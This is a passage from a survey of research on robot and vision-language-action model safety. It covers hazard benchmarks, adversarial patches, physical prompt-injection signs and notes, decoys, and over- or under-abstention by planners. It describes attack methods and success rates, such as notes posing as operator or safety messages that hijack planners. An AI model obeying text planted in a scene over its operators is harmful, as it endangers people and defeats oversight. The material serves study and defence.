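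One way to separate the two explanations is to ask a model for a prediction without requiring it to act. Liu and colleagues showed models a scene and a proposed action, and asked whether the action was safe or hazardous. They describe the models' accuracy as near chance, and well below that on questions about the layout, such as whether one object supports another. This favours the explanation that the models lack the knowledge. A model could identify the book as holding up the weight and still not predict what would happen when the book moved.

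But this test covered vision-language models, planners and world models. A policy such as π0 outputs movements and can't answer questions, so its predictions remain unknown. Explicit safety prompts also improved some models' answers, so those models already had some of the relevant knowledge. The prompts didn't improve the answers of smaller open models.

The gate experiments support this more strongly. Liu and colleagues also tested the second model without training it on EnvTrap. The table combines the results for OpenVLA and π0.

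| Set-up | Hazards in traps | Success in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Gate without EnvTrap training | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| Same gate, prompted to reason about safety | 20.3% | 67.2% |
| Gate trained on EnvTrap | 7.1% | 81.8% |
| No gate, policy trained on safe ways to do the tasks | 49.3% | 37.9% |

A gate that blocked actions at random would reduce hazards and successes by the same proportion. The untrained gate cut hazards by 70% but successes by only 34%, and with a safety prompt it cut them by 77% and 24%. So an ordinary vision-language model already had useful information about which actions were dangerous. Training on EnvTrap made it much more selective, so this information had been incomplete.

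Both explanations therefore seem partly right for the systems as a whole. General models contain some information about these hazards, but imitation does not train a policy to use it, and better information also helps. For π0, the question will stay open until researchers look for such a forecast inside the network and test whether the arm's movements depend on it.

Planners provide clearer examples of knowledge that goes unused. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent that discusses the obstacles in its way in its written reasoning but ignores them in its plans. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* reports that even models with strong perception refused almost none of the hazardous instructions in the AGENTSAFE benchmark.

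### When the instruction names the danger

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, April 2026 preprint) tested whether policies would refuse a dangerous task. It used pairs of simulated tasks that need almost the same movement, but one is safe and the other is dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In another, it inserts something into a harmless slot or a power socket. The instruction also differs within each pair, so in the dangerous version the robot is told to put the power bank on the stovetop. HazardArena therefore tests foresight less directly than EnvTrap, where the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from the layout.

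Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then tested them on both the safe and dangerous versions. As training went on, the policies got better at the safe tasks and also completed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers call this "hazard amplification". It is unsurprising, since the training contained no refusals, but it means that a policy can look safe in tests early in training only because it lacks the skill to do damage.

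To tell whether a robot avoided a hazard or merely lacked the skill to cause it, the researchers recorded whether the robot came within 10 cm of the relevant object, whether it reached a point from which the hazard was nearly inevitable, and whether it completed the task. π0 reached that critical point in 80% of attempts at the power socket, compared with 78% at the harmless slot. The model NORA completed the socket task slightly less often than the model VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached the critical point much more often (62% against 46%), so completion rates alone would make NORA look safer when it is the more dangerous of the two.

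Chen and colleagues then gave the policies an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm received a dangerous instruction, moved towards the objects and returned to its resting position. The table shows how π0 changed.

| Setting and training | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, safe demonstrations only | 36% | 33% |
| Simulation, with refusals added | 36% | 4% |
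| Real robot arm, safe demonstrations only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Real robot arm, with refusals added | 47.4% | 0.4% |

In 100 trials on the real arm, the policy trained only on safe demonstrations passed a dangerous object to a soft mannequin representing a baby 82 times. The policy whose training also included refusals never passed it the object.

The loss function was the same before and after, so π0 could already learn to distinguish these tasks and had only lacked examples of refusing them. That supports the view that the objective was a large part of the problem, at least when the instruction reveals the danger. But the remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs whose safe and dangerous versions looked and sounded alike, which suggests that the policy had partly learned to recognise certain phrases and objects. The example refusals also came from the same system that generated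 the test scenarios. In EnvTrap, where the wording does not reveal the danger, training a policy on safer behaviour worked much less well.

Chen and colleagues also tried a gate, using the larger Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge without special training. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test, but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. Chen and colleagues take the judge's successes as a sign that the models inside VLAs have safety knowledge that action training suppresses or fails to use. But the judge is a separate model about ten times the size of π0, so its knowledge is only indirect evidence about π0's.

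Throwing away a wallet is harmful only because someone wants to keep it, unlike the danger from a socket, which is present in any kitchen. Throwing away the tablets is the same kind of mistake as throwing away the wallet, because their owner wants to keep them. Since this judge fails on property, a gate that used it might well have allowed the robot to throw them away.

### From safe answers to safe actions

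The first of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV safety benchmarks appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The paper also tested "constitutions", which are written rules of safe behaviour that a developer adds to a model's prompt. Automatically revising one constitution raised its agreement with the benchmark's safety judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%.

Early ASIMOV tests scored models' answers to questions about safety. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) measured how often a model agreed with humans on whether something was safe, using images and scenarios based on real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a second version, which added questions about the severity of a risk and the consequences of an action. On tasks based on injury reports, the Gemini Robotics-ER models improved on the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% with text and 10% with video,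 according to *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a blog post by the software vendor Labellerr. These tests resemble the questions that Liu and colleagues put to their models. A good score shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but not that a robot's arm would stop.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced it in July alongside Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner that calls a VLA as a tool. The benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models on two related tests, one on following safety instructions and one on detecting nearby people. The model also stopped a humanoid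 robot when a person came close and let it resume once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results, and stopping for a person who is already there requires less foresight than predicting that a pile will collapse.

A planner's veto is also coarser than EnvTrap's gate. If the planner calls the VLA with "clear the desk", the call itself contains nothing unsafe. The danger depends on which object the arm picks up first, so the planner can prevent the fall only if it detects the heavy object on top of the book and breaks the job into smaller steps.

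## Misleading objects, images and signs

The attacker in EnvTrap could only move objects already in the room. Someone who can add objects has other ways to mislead a robot. A meaningless printed pattern can disturb the signals that a vision model computes from the camera image, making the robot's arm move incorrectly. A written sign can mislead a model that reads it correctly, because the model has no separate channel for its operator's commands. A decoy, such as a wooden rocket launcher that an army leaves in a field, can mislead a robot even when its cameras are accurate.

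The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Better vision would probably make the pattern less effective, but it could make the sign more effective, since a model has to read a sign before it can follow it. Better vision may not help against a decoy that would also fool a person.

### Patterns that disturb a vision model

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to disrupt a vision model when it appears in a camera's view. The model divides each image into small squares and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each square. Later parts of the network use these features to match a word such as "bowl" to a place in the image. The features of each square also depend on the rest of the image, so a patch on one side of a table can change the features computed for a bowl on the other side.

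How realistic such an attack is depends largely on what the attacker has to know. Making the patch in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) requires access to the parameters of the parts of a VLA that encode images and text, but not to the rest of the model or any details of the robot. An attacker could get these parameters if the developer had built on a published encoder. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has information from inside the model and has watched the beginning of the task.

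Other attacks from 2026 need only the ability to send inputs to the model and record its actions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, 2026) used this access to design a patterned ball 6 cm across, and Han, Yao and colleagues (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026) used it to design patches that look like ordinary pictures. Each patch took roughly 200,000 queries, so a company that sells access to its model might notice or limit the attempt.

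The table shows how often robots completed their tasks with and without these items. For the natural-looking patches, the results are for the versions that needed only queries.

| Setting | Model | Added item | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | OpenVLA | Ordinary picture | 76.5% | 60.5% |
| Simulation | OpenVLA | Natural-looking patch | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Simulation | π0-FAST | Ordinary picture | 85.5% | 79.2% |
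| Simulation | π0-FAST | Natural-looking patch | 85.5% | 0% |
| Simulation, clean table | π0 | Patterned ball | 75.1% | 36.4% |
| Simulation, cluttered table | π0 | Patterned ball | 35.4% | 1.9% |
| Real arm, bottle into pot | OpenVLA | Printed patch | 72% | 12% |
| Real arm, toy between bowls | OpenVLA | Printed patch | 58% | 8% |
| Real two-armed robot | π0 | Patterned ball | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| Real two-armed robot | RDT | Patterned ball | 43.2% | 17.6% |

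The rows with an ordinary picture are the most useful control because they separate the effect of having any unfamiliar picture in view from the effect of the patch's pattern. An ordinary picture lowered OpenVLA's success by 16 points, about a quarter of the 62.5 points it lost with the patch, and the pattern itself accounts for the rest. π0-FAST, a version of π0, was less sensitive to an ordinary picture but failed every time with the patch.

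No such control is reported for the tests on real robots. Wang and colleagues placed an 18 cm square patch on a rigid support, facing an overhead camera, and ran 50 trials of each task with it and 50 without. The drop from 72% to 12% is far too large to be chance, but some of it may have come from having any large print in view. The same applies to the ball. Its effect on the real robot was about four-fifths as large as in simulation, which suggests that the pattern still worked reasonably well when printed and seen in changing light.

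The results Han and colleagues report under the heading "physical" are easy to misread, because they designed the patches on a model trained with real-world images but tested them in the LIBERO simulation. They tested a real arm on a single task, putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, carried on when somebody removed it, and stopped again when it came back. They give no success rate for this test and don't report trying a harmless picture.

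"Attack success rate" can also be misleading in these studies. Wang and colleagues count every failed run as a success for the attacker, including runs that would have failed anyway. On that measure, their patch succeeded in 81% of simulated runs when the attacker had watched the first 30 frames, and in 59% when it had watched only ten. In the other team's simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time with nothing added to the scene.

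Wang and colleagues' patch causes irregular movements, which are sabotage under the earlier definition. Freezing the arm is closer to deception, because a robot should stay still when there is nothing to do. However, the patch does not show the robot an empty table or anything else that a person could recognise as evidence.

### Defences against patterns

The easiest defence is to process the image before the model receives it. Slight blurring or stronger compression might destroy the fine detail that a pattern depends on, but would also remove detail that the robot needs. Wang and colleagues tried both, and the average attack success rate in simulation fell only from 81.0% to 80.2% with blur and 79.2% with compression.

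Xu and colleagues instead retrain the image encoder. Let $E$ be the original encoder, $E'$ the retrained one, $v$ a camera image and $v \oplus \delta$ the same image with a patch $\delta$ pasted into it. In outline, training minimises

$$d\big(E'(v \oplus \delta),\, E(v)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(E'(v),\, E(v)\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two sets of features and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The first term pushes the encoder to produce the same features whether or not the patch is there. The second keeps it close to the original on normal images, since a robot that resists patches but can no longer find a bowl is no use. During training, the team keeps changing the patch so that the encoder does not just learn to ignore a single pattern.

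They report that this made OpenVLA more resistant both to their own patch and to earlier designs. All the tests were in simulation, so they don't show whether the defence works on a printed patch under real light. An encoder that learns to disregard unusual printed squares might also disregard a warning label, and this wouldn't affect its success rate on LIBERO, where the tasks don't depend on labels.

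### Signs that a model follows

In a robot that uses a vision-language model, the camera image and the written prompt meet inside one network. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

where $f_v$ encodes the image $I$, $f_t$ encodes the prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ combines them to produce the answer $y$. A sign's words arrive through $I$, like the handwriting on the owner's table. Nothing in this design reserves commands for $p$, so a sentence in the picture can influence the answer just as a sentence in the prompt can. Physical prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a scene that a model reads and treats as an instruction.

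CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", tested such signs on four systems. One chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, CloudTrack searched for a particular car from the air, DriveLM chose driving actions from street photographs, and the fourth drove a small robotic car in a university building. Each ran on either GPT-4o or the smaller open model InternVL2.5-8B. The highest reported success rates are 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving, 72.8% for landing and at least 87% on the robotic car. The 95.5% appears in the summary, but the detailed results give 92.0% and 92.5% for the two models. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 68.1% for landing.

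Those maximums do not show the large difference between the models. The next table gives how often each model produced the attacker's intended answer on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking a car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
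| Driving, street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's driving action in a third of cases with no sign present, and adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. It drove worse than GPT-4o, but signs affected it less. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading ability, consistent with the concern that better vision can make signs more effective.

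Some plain signs failed, including one reading "Go Onward" that a person held up in a scene with pedestrians on a crossing. The driving system, using GPT-4o, correctly chose to stop. A sign reading "Proceed" also failed, but the same word in different colours succeeded. In the landing test with GPT-4o, signs with wording from the team's list worked 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% once the team had tuned the colours. Signs with poor wording worked only 6.3% of the time, even with tuned colours. The researchers don't know why colour matters so much. The high rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can practise on the same model beforehand, and a passer-by with a handwritten sign would probably succeed less often.

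The robotic car results count the commands the model gave for photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The comparison without an attack also had no sign, so it doesn't show how the model would have responded to a harmless one. The landing test in a flight simulator is closer to a complete system. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but in 92% of runs it landed on a roof covered in debris when that roof had a sign saying it was safe.

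GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it could still describe the danger despite the sign. With another vehicle directly ahead, the model noted that the car could crash if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving was safe. An attentive driver would presumably have given more weight to the vehicle than to the words attached to it.

### Notes beside the sorting baskets

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) tested how printed notes affect planners for robot arms. The researchers photographed a table with three coloured baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables, then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B to plan where to put a fruit. The fruit belonged in the blue basket, but a printed note on the table said something else. They tried 20 notes, three arrangements of the table and three wordings of the command,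 and repeated each combination ten times. The study scored only the plans, and no robot arm carried them out.

The notes produced the attacker's intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini and 5.0% with Qwen. A control note reading "Have a nice day!" never produced that result, so the presence of writing alone was not the cause. This is a better control than CHAI's bare scene, which could not rule out that explanation.

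These rates are far below CHAI's for GPT-4o, but they are averages over very different notes. Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Default fruit basket", never worked on any model. Notes that claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety procedure worked in 57–80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. If the researchers had written only notes like these, the headline rate would have been more than twice as high. Unlike CHAI's designers, they also hadn't tuned their notes to the models. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacks chosen as well as the model.

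A more detailed command sometimes made the robot more vulnerable to misleading notes. When the operator asked only for a fruit in the blue basket, notes that rewrote the sorting rule never worked. When the operator spelled out the whole rule (fruit in blue, vegetables in green, everything else in red), the same notes worked in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives a note something to overwrite. Giving a robot fuller instructions may therefore not make it safer.

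The number of trials makes the results look more precise than they are. The 1,800 attack trials per model cover only 180 different combinations of note, table and command, each repeated ten times. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so the repeats would mostly agree.

Each model also wrote a short reason for its plan, and in 99.9% of successful attacks the reason mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues call this "conscious compliance". "Conscious" is too strong a word, because the models wrote the reason after the plan and the study used a keyword search to detect mentions of the note. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the models had simply misread the scene.

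They attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention, saying that it ignored most notes but complied whenever it mentioned one. This explanation is less convincing because their own figures contradict it. Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and complied in about 90. The same calculation for each model shows that GPT-4o complied with roughly 77% of the notes it mentioned, Gemini with 58% and Qwen with 21%. Qwen also mentioned notes least often, so inattention may explain part of its result, but it seems to have been better at rejecting them as well.

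GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so these rates may not apply to robots built on newer models.

### Orders and false claims

Some of these signs, such as one saying that a roof is safe, made claims rather than giving instructions like "Proceed". In the tracking test, the attacker used the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" as a decoy on a civilian car, which CloudTrack then identified as the police car it was looking for. One of the notes beside the baskets said that the blue basket was "disabled", and GPT-4o reasoned that it therefore could not do what the operator had asked.

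Separating commands from everything else would deal with "Proceed" but not with these claims. A robot that accepts orders only from its owner could still throw the tablets away because they are falsely labelled as expired. It can't simply ignore such claims, just as it can't simply ignore "wet floor" signs.

### What it costs to ignore text

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences. One added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore instructions that appear in the scene. Another sent the plan to the same model in a separate call and asked whether the plan followed the operator's command. The last used software to find and cover any writing in the image before the model received it. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked.

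| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering up all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning is easy to add and eliminated nearly all the successful attacks on Gemini, but GPT-4o still acted on two of the notes every time when the command spelled out the sorting rule. One was a claim that the blue basket was disabled, which a warning about "instructions" arguably doesn't cover. The other was an order not to use the blue basket, so the difference between orders and claims doesn't fully explain the failures.

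Checking the plan takes a second call to the model, which adds delay. The checker receives the same image, including the note, so a note that misled the planner can also mislead the checker. Most of the attacks that still worked on Gemini used notes about safety or calibration.

Covering the text worked perfectly in this test, and none of the defences made the models worse at the task, but sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. With the text covered, the robot at the owner's table would no longer read "throw everything away" on the sheet of paper, but it also couldn't read the name and expiry date on the tablets. A car that ignores text could still recognise a stop sign by its shape and colour, but it couldn't read a temporary notice that a bridge is closed. The result also depends on the software finding all the writing, which is easier with a clear printed note in a fixed position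 than with handwriting on a crumpled bag.

The robot could instead check who issued an instruction. According to UC Santa Cruz's announcement, the team plans to work on authenticating written instructions, and Burbano and colleagues discuss where authentication would work. A household is a small, known group, so its robot could accept commands only from members. On a public street, important instructions often come from strangers. For example, a worker with a handwritten sign may be directing traffic around a hole, and self-driving cars reportedly already have difficulty with such workers. Requiring a digital signature from everyone who directs traffic would make cars harder to deceive but less able to respond in an emergency.

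### Decoys in the war in Ukraine

A decoy is a false object that misleads an observer without interfering with perception or giving instructions. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. As one side in the war, Ukraine had reasons to exaggerate this figure. Russian drones filmed the replicas and passed on their positions. The cameras worked, and the replicas had the right shape and stood in plausible places.

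The replicas probably deceived people more than machines. A person had to look at the drone's pictures and choose the target, and a missile that flies to set coordinates doesn't need to recognise anything. By contrast, the Marines Scharre describes had to evade the software first.

Some weapons compare a camera image taken near the end of the flight with a stored image of the target, so a false appearance could mislead them. In 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. This disguise exploits distribution shift, since few training images would show a bomber covered in tyres. Satellites also photographed decoys at Russian bases, in the form of aircraft outlines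 painted on the ground. Public evidence confirms the use of tyres and painted outlines, but not whether either ever diverted an image-guided weapon.

Training on pictures of known decoys can help, at least until the other side changes the design. But a system trained to reject decoy rocket launchers will also reject some real ones, and how serious that kind of error is depends on the task. Missing a real target may be much less serious for a weapon than hitting something that only looks like one, but a car that mistakes a real pedestrian for a cardboard figure makes a worse error than one that does the reverse.

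### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In July 2023, the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel published videos showing that a traffic cone placed on the bonnet of a driverless Cruise or Waymo taxi stopped it until someone removed the cone. The group opposed the expansion of both services, which California's Public Utilities Commission approved that August.

Putting cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis was mainly obstruction, though people often describe it as tricking the cars. The cone was really there, and a car with an unexplained object on it has good reason to stay where it is. Placing a cone in an empty lane to suggest roadworks would be deception, because cones in a lane usually mean that the lane is closed. A human driver would have got out and removed the cone from the bonnet. The taxi could not, so understanding the situation better would have helped it mainly to call somebody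 who could.

A car that drives on with a cone on its bonnet may hurt the person who put it there, or drive with a blocked sensor. Three months later, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian when it moved after its software had misinterpreted an event. Stopping is usually the safer error, though it lets anyone with a cone take a taxi out of service and block the lane behind it.

### When several sensors help

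Another common defence is to add sensors and compare them. The chance that an attacker fools both of two sensors, $A$ and $B$, is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

If a pattern fools each of two sensors 10% of the time and the failures are independent, it fools both only 1% of the time. If the sensors always fail together, it fools both 10% of the time, and the second sensor adds expense but no protection against the pattern.

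Yang and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that had three cameras, one overhead and one on each wrist. On a clean table, π0's success rate fell by 18.6 points when the patterned ball was in view of one camera, by 31.2 with two and by 39.9 with all three. The extra cameras therefore limited the damage only while the ball was out of their view. All three sent images to the same model, so the pattern could disrupt it through any of them.

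A sensor that measures something different, such as lidar, is more useful. Lidar measures distance, which the words on a sign don't affect. In the robotic car test, it would have detected the vehicle ahead despite the sign, and a simple rule against driving into solid objects could have overridden the model's command. But lidar could not have shown CloudTrack whether a car belonged to the police, and a wooden rocket launcher would have matched a real one in size and shape. The taxi with the cone on its bonnet would still have stopped even if every sensor had been correct.

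Extra sensors add expense, and their readings can conflict. If a robot stops whenever any sensor detects a hazard, each additional sensor adds false alarms, and an attacker can stop the robot by disturbing just one. If the robot follows the majority instead, it may ignore the only sensor that has detected a child.

### How people treat a suspicious sign

A person who finds a note saying "throw everything away" next to somebody's medicine would probably not obey it. They would wonder who wrote it, whether it was meant for them and whether "everything" included the tablets, and they would ask if they were still unsure. The same person would walk around a "wet floor" sign without considering these questions.

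The difference is reasonable, because the two mistakes have different costs. Let $q$ be the probability that a sign is genuine, $C_f$ the cost of obeying a false one and $C_g$ the cost of ignoring a genuine one. Obeying is the better choice when

$$q > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_g}$$

Suppose that slipping on a wet floor is 99 times as bad as walking around a dry one. The robot should then obey the sign if there is more than a 1% chance that it is genuine. If wrongly throwing away medicine is 99 times as bad as leaving some rubbish on the table, the robot should be more than 99% sure that the note is genuine before obeying it. The numbers are invented, but they show why a single rule for all text, whether "obey" or "ignore", would work badly for a robot.

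Burbano and colleagues similarly argue, though without calculations, that a robot has to decide whether an instruction it has read is appropriate, given its physical state, its surroundings and its mission. GPT-4o did this when it stopped for the pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to go on. It failed to do so when the sign's colours were changed, although the word was the same and the pedestrians were still there. A person might give more weight to a sign whose colours made it look more official, but that would hardly justify driving into pedestrians.

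However, people can also be swayed by false authority. In an experiment published by the psychologist Leonard Bickman in 1974, pedestrians in Brooklyn were more likely to follow a stranger's odd requests when he wore a guard's uniform. The notes that worked best on GPT-4o and Gemini were similarly presented as coming from an operator or a safety procedure. Neither sign study had a human comparison group like EnvTrap's, so it is unclear how many people would have put the fruit in the wrong basket after reading that the right one was out of use. Quite a few might have, with some justification, since signs like this are how people normally learn that something is broken.

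Bystanders offer some protection too, because they can read a suspicious sign and take it down. But CHAI's signs could also work in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which people nearby might not understand.

The rule based on the consequences of mistakes has its own weakness, because a robot that requires little evidence to become more cautious is easy to stop. Some of the most effective notes in the basket study were fake safety warnings. A household robot can often resolve the doubt by asking its owner, which causes a short delay. But a driverless taxi that finds a handwritten "road closed" sign at night may have to wait for a remote operator, who can see only the same camera images.

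## Misleading instructions from operators

A household robot that finds a suspicious note can ask its owner about it, but the owner may also be wrong or lying. An owner who asks for the tablets on the kitchen counter, forgetting that they are on the living-room table, is giving a false-premise instruction, which assumes something untrue about the scene. "Put that away" is a vague instruction because it doesn't identify the object or where it should go. An owner who passes the tablets off as sweets is telling a plausible lie about the scene. An operator may also invent an innocent reason for a harmful request. Lindahl (2025) describes a study of robots run by language models in which every model approved at least one command that could result in serious harm, so developers can't count on the model to refuse.

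When a request is mistaken or vague, a robot can't carry it out properly, so it should often abstain, either by withholding an action or by asking a question. But a robot that questions every instruction won't finish its tasks.

### Requests that a robot should decline or query

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, measured how often planners abstain. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, combines 1,250 images from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. To produce the instructions, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in each image with their colours, sizes and states. Fixed rules then picked out possible problems, such as two red bowls, and templates turned each problem into an instruction, such as "pick up the red bowl".

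Six vision-language models received an image and an instruction, and replied with what they would do as the robot. Another model classified each reply as acting or abstaining, and matched human judgments on 97.5% of a sample of 200. The test scored only the written replies, and no robot carried them out. The table shows abstention rates for the best model and for a planner that Google built for robots.

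| Problem | Example | Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object is missing | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 1,250 | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Several objects fit | "Move the wooden block", with several blocks | 420 | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Words are too vague | "Move that over there", with no gesture | 1,246 | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Depends on taste | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 31.8% | 60.3% |
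| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Robot lacks the ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 36.3% | 16.6% |
| Already done | "Turn off the monitor", when it is off | 957 | 28.5% | 7.0% |
| All | | 6,069 | 39.0% | 16.5% |

The other four models abstained on between 9.2% and 26.4% of the instructions. Yeke and colleagues use "false premise" only for requests that are already fulfilled, but asking for a duck that isn't there also assumes something untrue. The models did best when the object was missing, abstaining 41.3% of the time on average, and worst when several objects fit the description, abstaining 2.6% of the time.

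A language model sorted GPT 5.4's roughly 5,300 failures by type. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT 5.4 picked one of several possible objects without asking. In 430 cases it invented a target, such as a red card that was not in the picture. More reasoning didn't help. GPT 5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with no reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting, perhaps because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to come up with a workaround.

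Some of these failures would hardly matter in a home. Either of two identical red bowls will usually do, but two similar strips of tablets may contain different medicines. In 287 cases, GPT 5.4 proposed to look for a missing object and pick it up once found, which counted as a failure. Proposing only to look for it would have counted as abstaining. A person sent to fetch a note they can't see would normally also plan to look for it and pick it up.

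The labels also depend on Claude's description of each image, so if Claude overlooked an object, a good instruction could be labeled as bad. Claude came second among the six models tested, and may have benefited because its own descriptions determined the right answers.

### Better prompts and ordinary requests

The low scores are partly due to the prompt. Yeke and colleagues' standard prompt told each model to reply with what it would do to complete the task, and didn't mention declining. They then tried adding a policy on when to abstain, a set of examples, or both. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview abstained 18.2% of the time with the standard prompt and 93.6% with both additions. GPT 5.4 Mini went from 15.4% to 88.6%.

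So the models could already recognise most of these problems and mainly lacked an instruction to act on them. But the policy listed the same kinds of problem that the benchmark contains, and the examples included one of each. The 93.6% therefore shows how well the planner recognises problems that its developers have described to it, and is weaker evidence about problems that nobody thought to list.

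A more serious gap is that the benchmark contains no valid instructions. A robot that refused every request would score 100%, so the results can't show whether the better prompts also made the models refuse ordinary jobs. The prompts included an instruction to carry out clear, feasible requests, and the examples included one such request, but the team didn't measure whether this prevented unnecessary refusals.

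Suppose a robot should decline or query 50 of its owner's next 1,000 requests. At the rates above, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview would catch about 47 of them with the better prompt, up from about 9. If the prompt also caused the robot to query one in ten of the 950 valid requests, the owner would have to answer 95 needless questions. Some owners would accept that when the robot is handling medicine, but probably not when it is handling plates.

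### Giving up before looking

A robot can also abstain too soon. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that search for objects in simulated buildings made from scans of real ones. The researchers started with instructions to find an object in a particular room. For each instruction, a language model wrote a second version naming a plausible object that wasn't there, and object-detection software checked every view of the room to confirm its absence. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%.

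Both cases in a pair have the same starting point and room. An agent has to reach the room, search it, and report whether the object is there. Unlike RoboAbstention, this setup penalises an agent that always gives up. The main test used 718 pairs in buildings that were not in the training data. The last column of the table is the third column divided by the second.

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Share of objects in the room seen | Correct once there |
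|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.5% | 63% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 66% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% | 80.9% | 56% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 82.1% | 64% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 82.8% | 66% |

Half of the instructions named an object that was there, so an agent that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time once it reached the room. None of these agents did much better than that. DUET, which learned from example searches, often stopped before it had searched enough. Su and colleagues explain that many routes through a room are reasonable, and that nothing in the examples marks when a search is complete.

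ROAM, the team's own system, uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to search it. It saw more of the room, but it also wrongly reported objects as missing. With GPT-3.5, 55.7% of those errors came from failing to reach the right room, 31.0% from trouble recognising the object, and 13.3% from a poorly directed search. A robot like this might report that the tablets aren't in the kitchen without having been there. The language models in these agents are old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

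Su and colleagues also combine these measures in one score, which simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S^r_i\, S^d_i\, C_i\, \min\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\ell_i}, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

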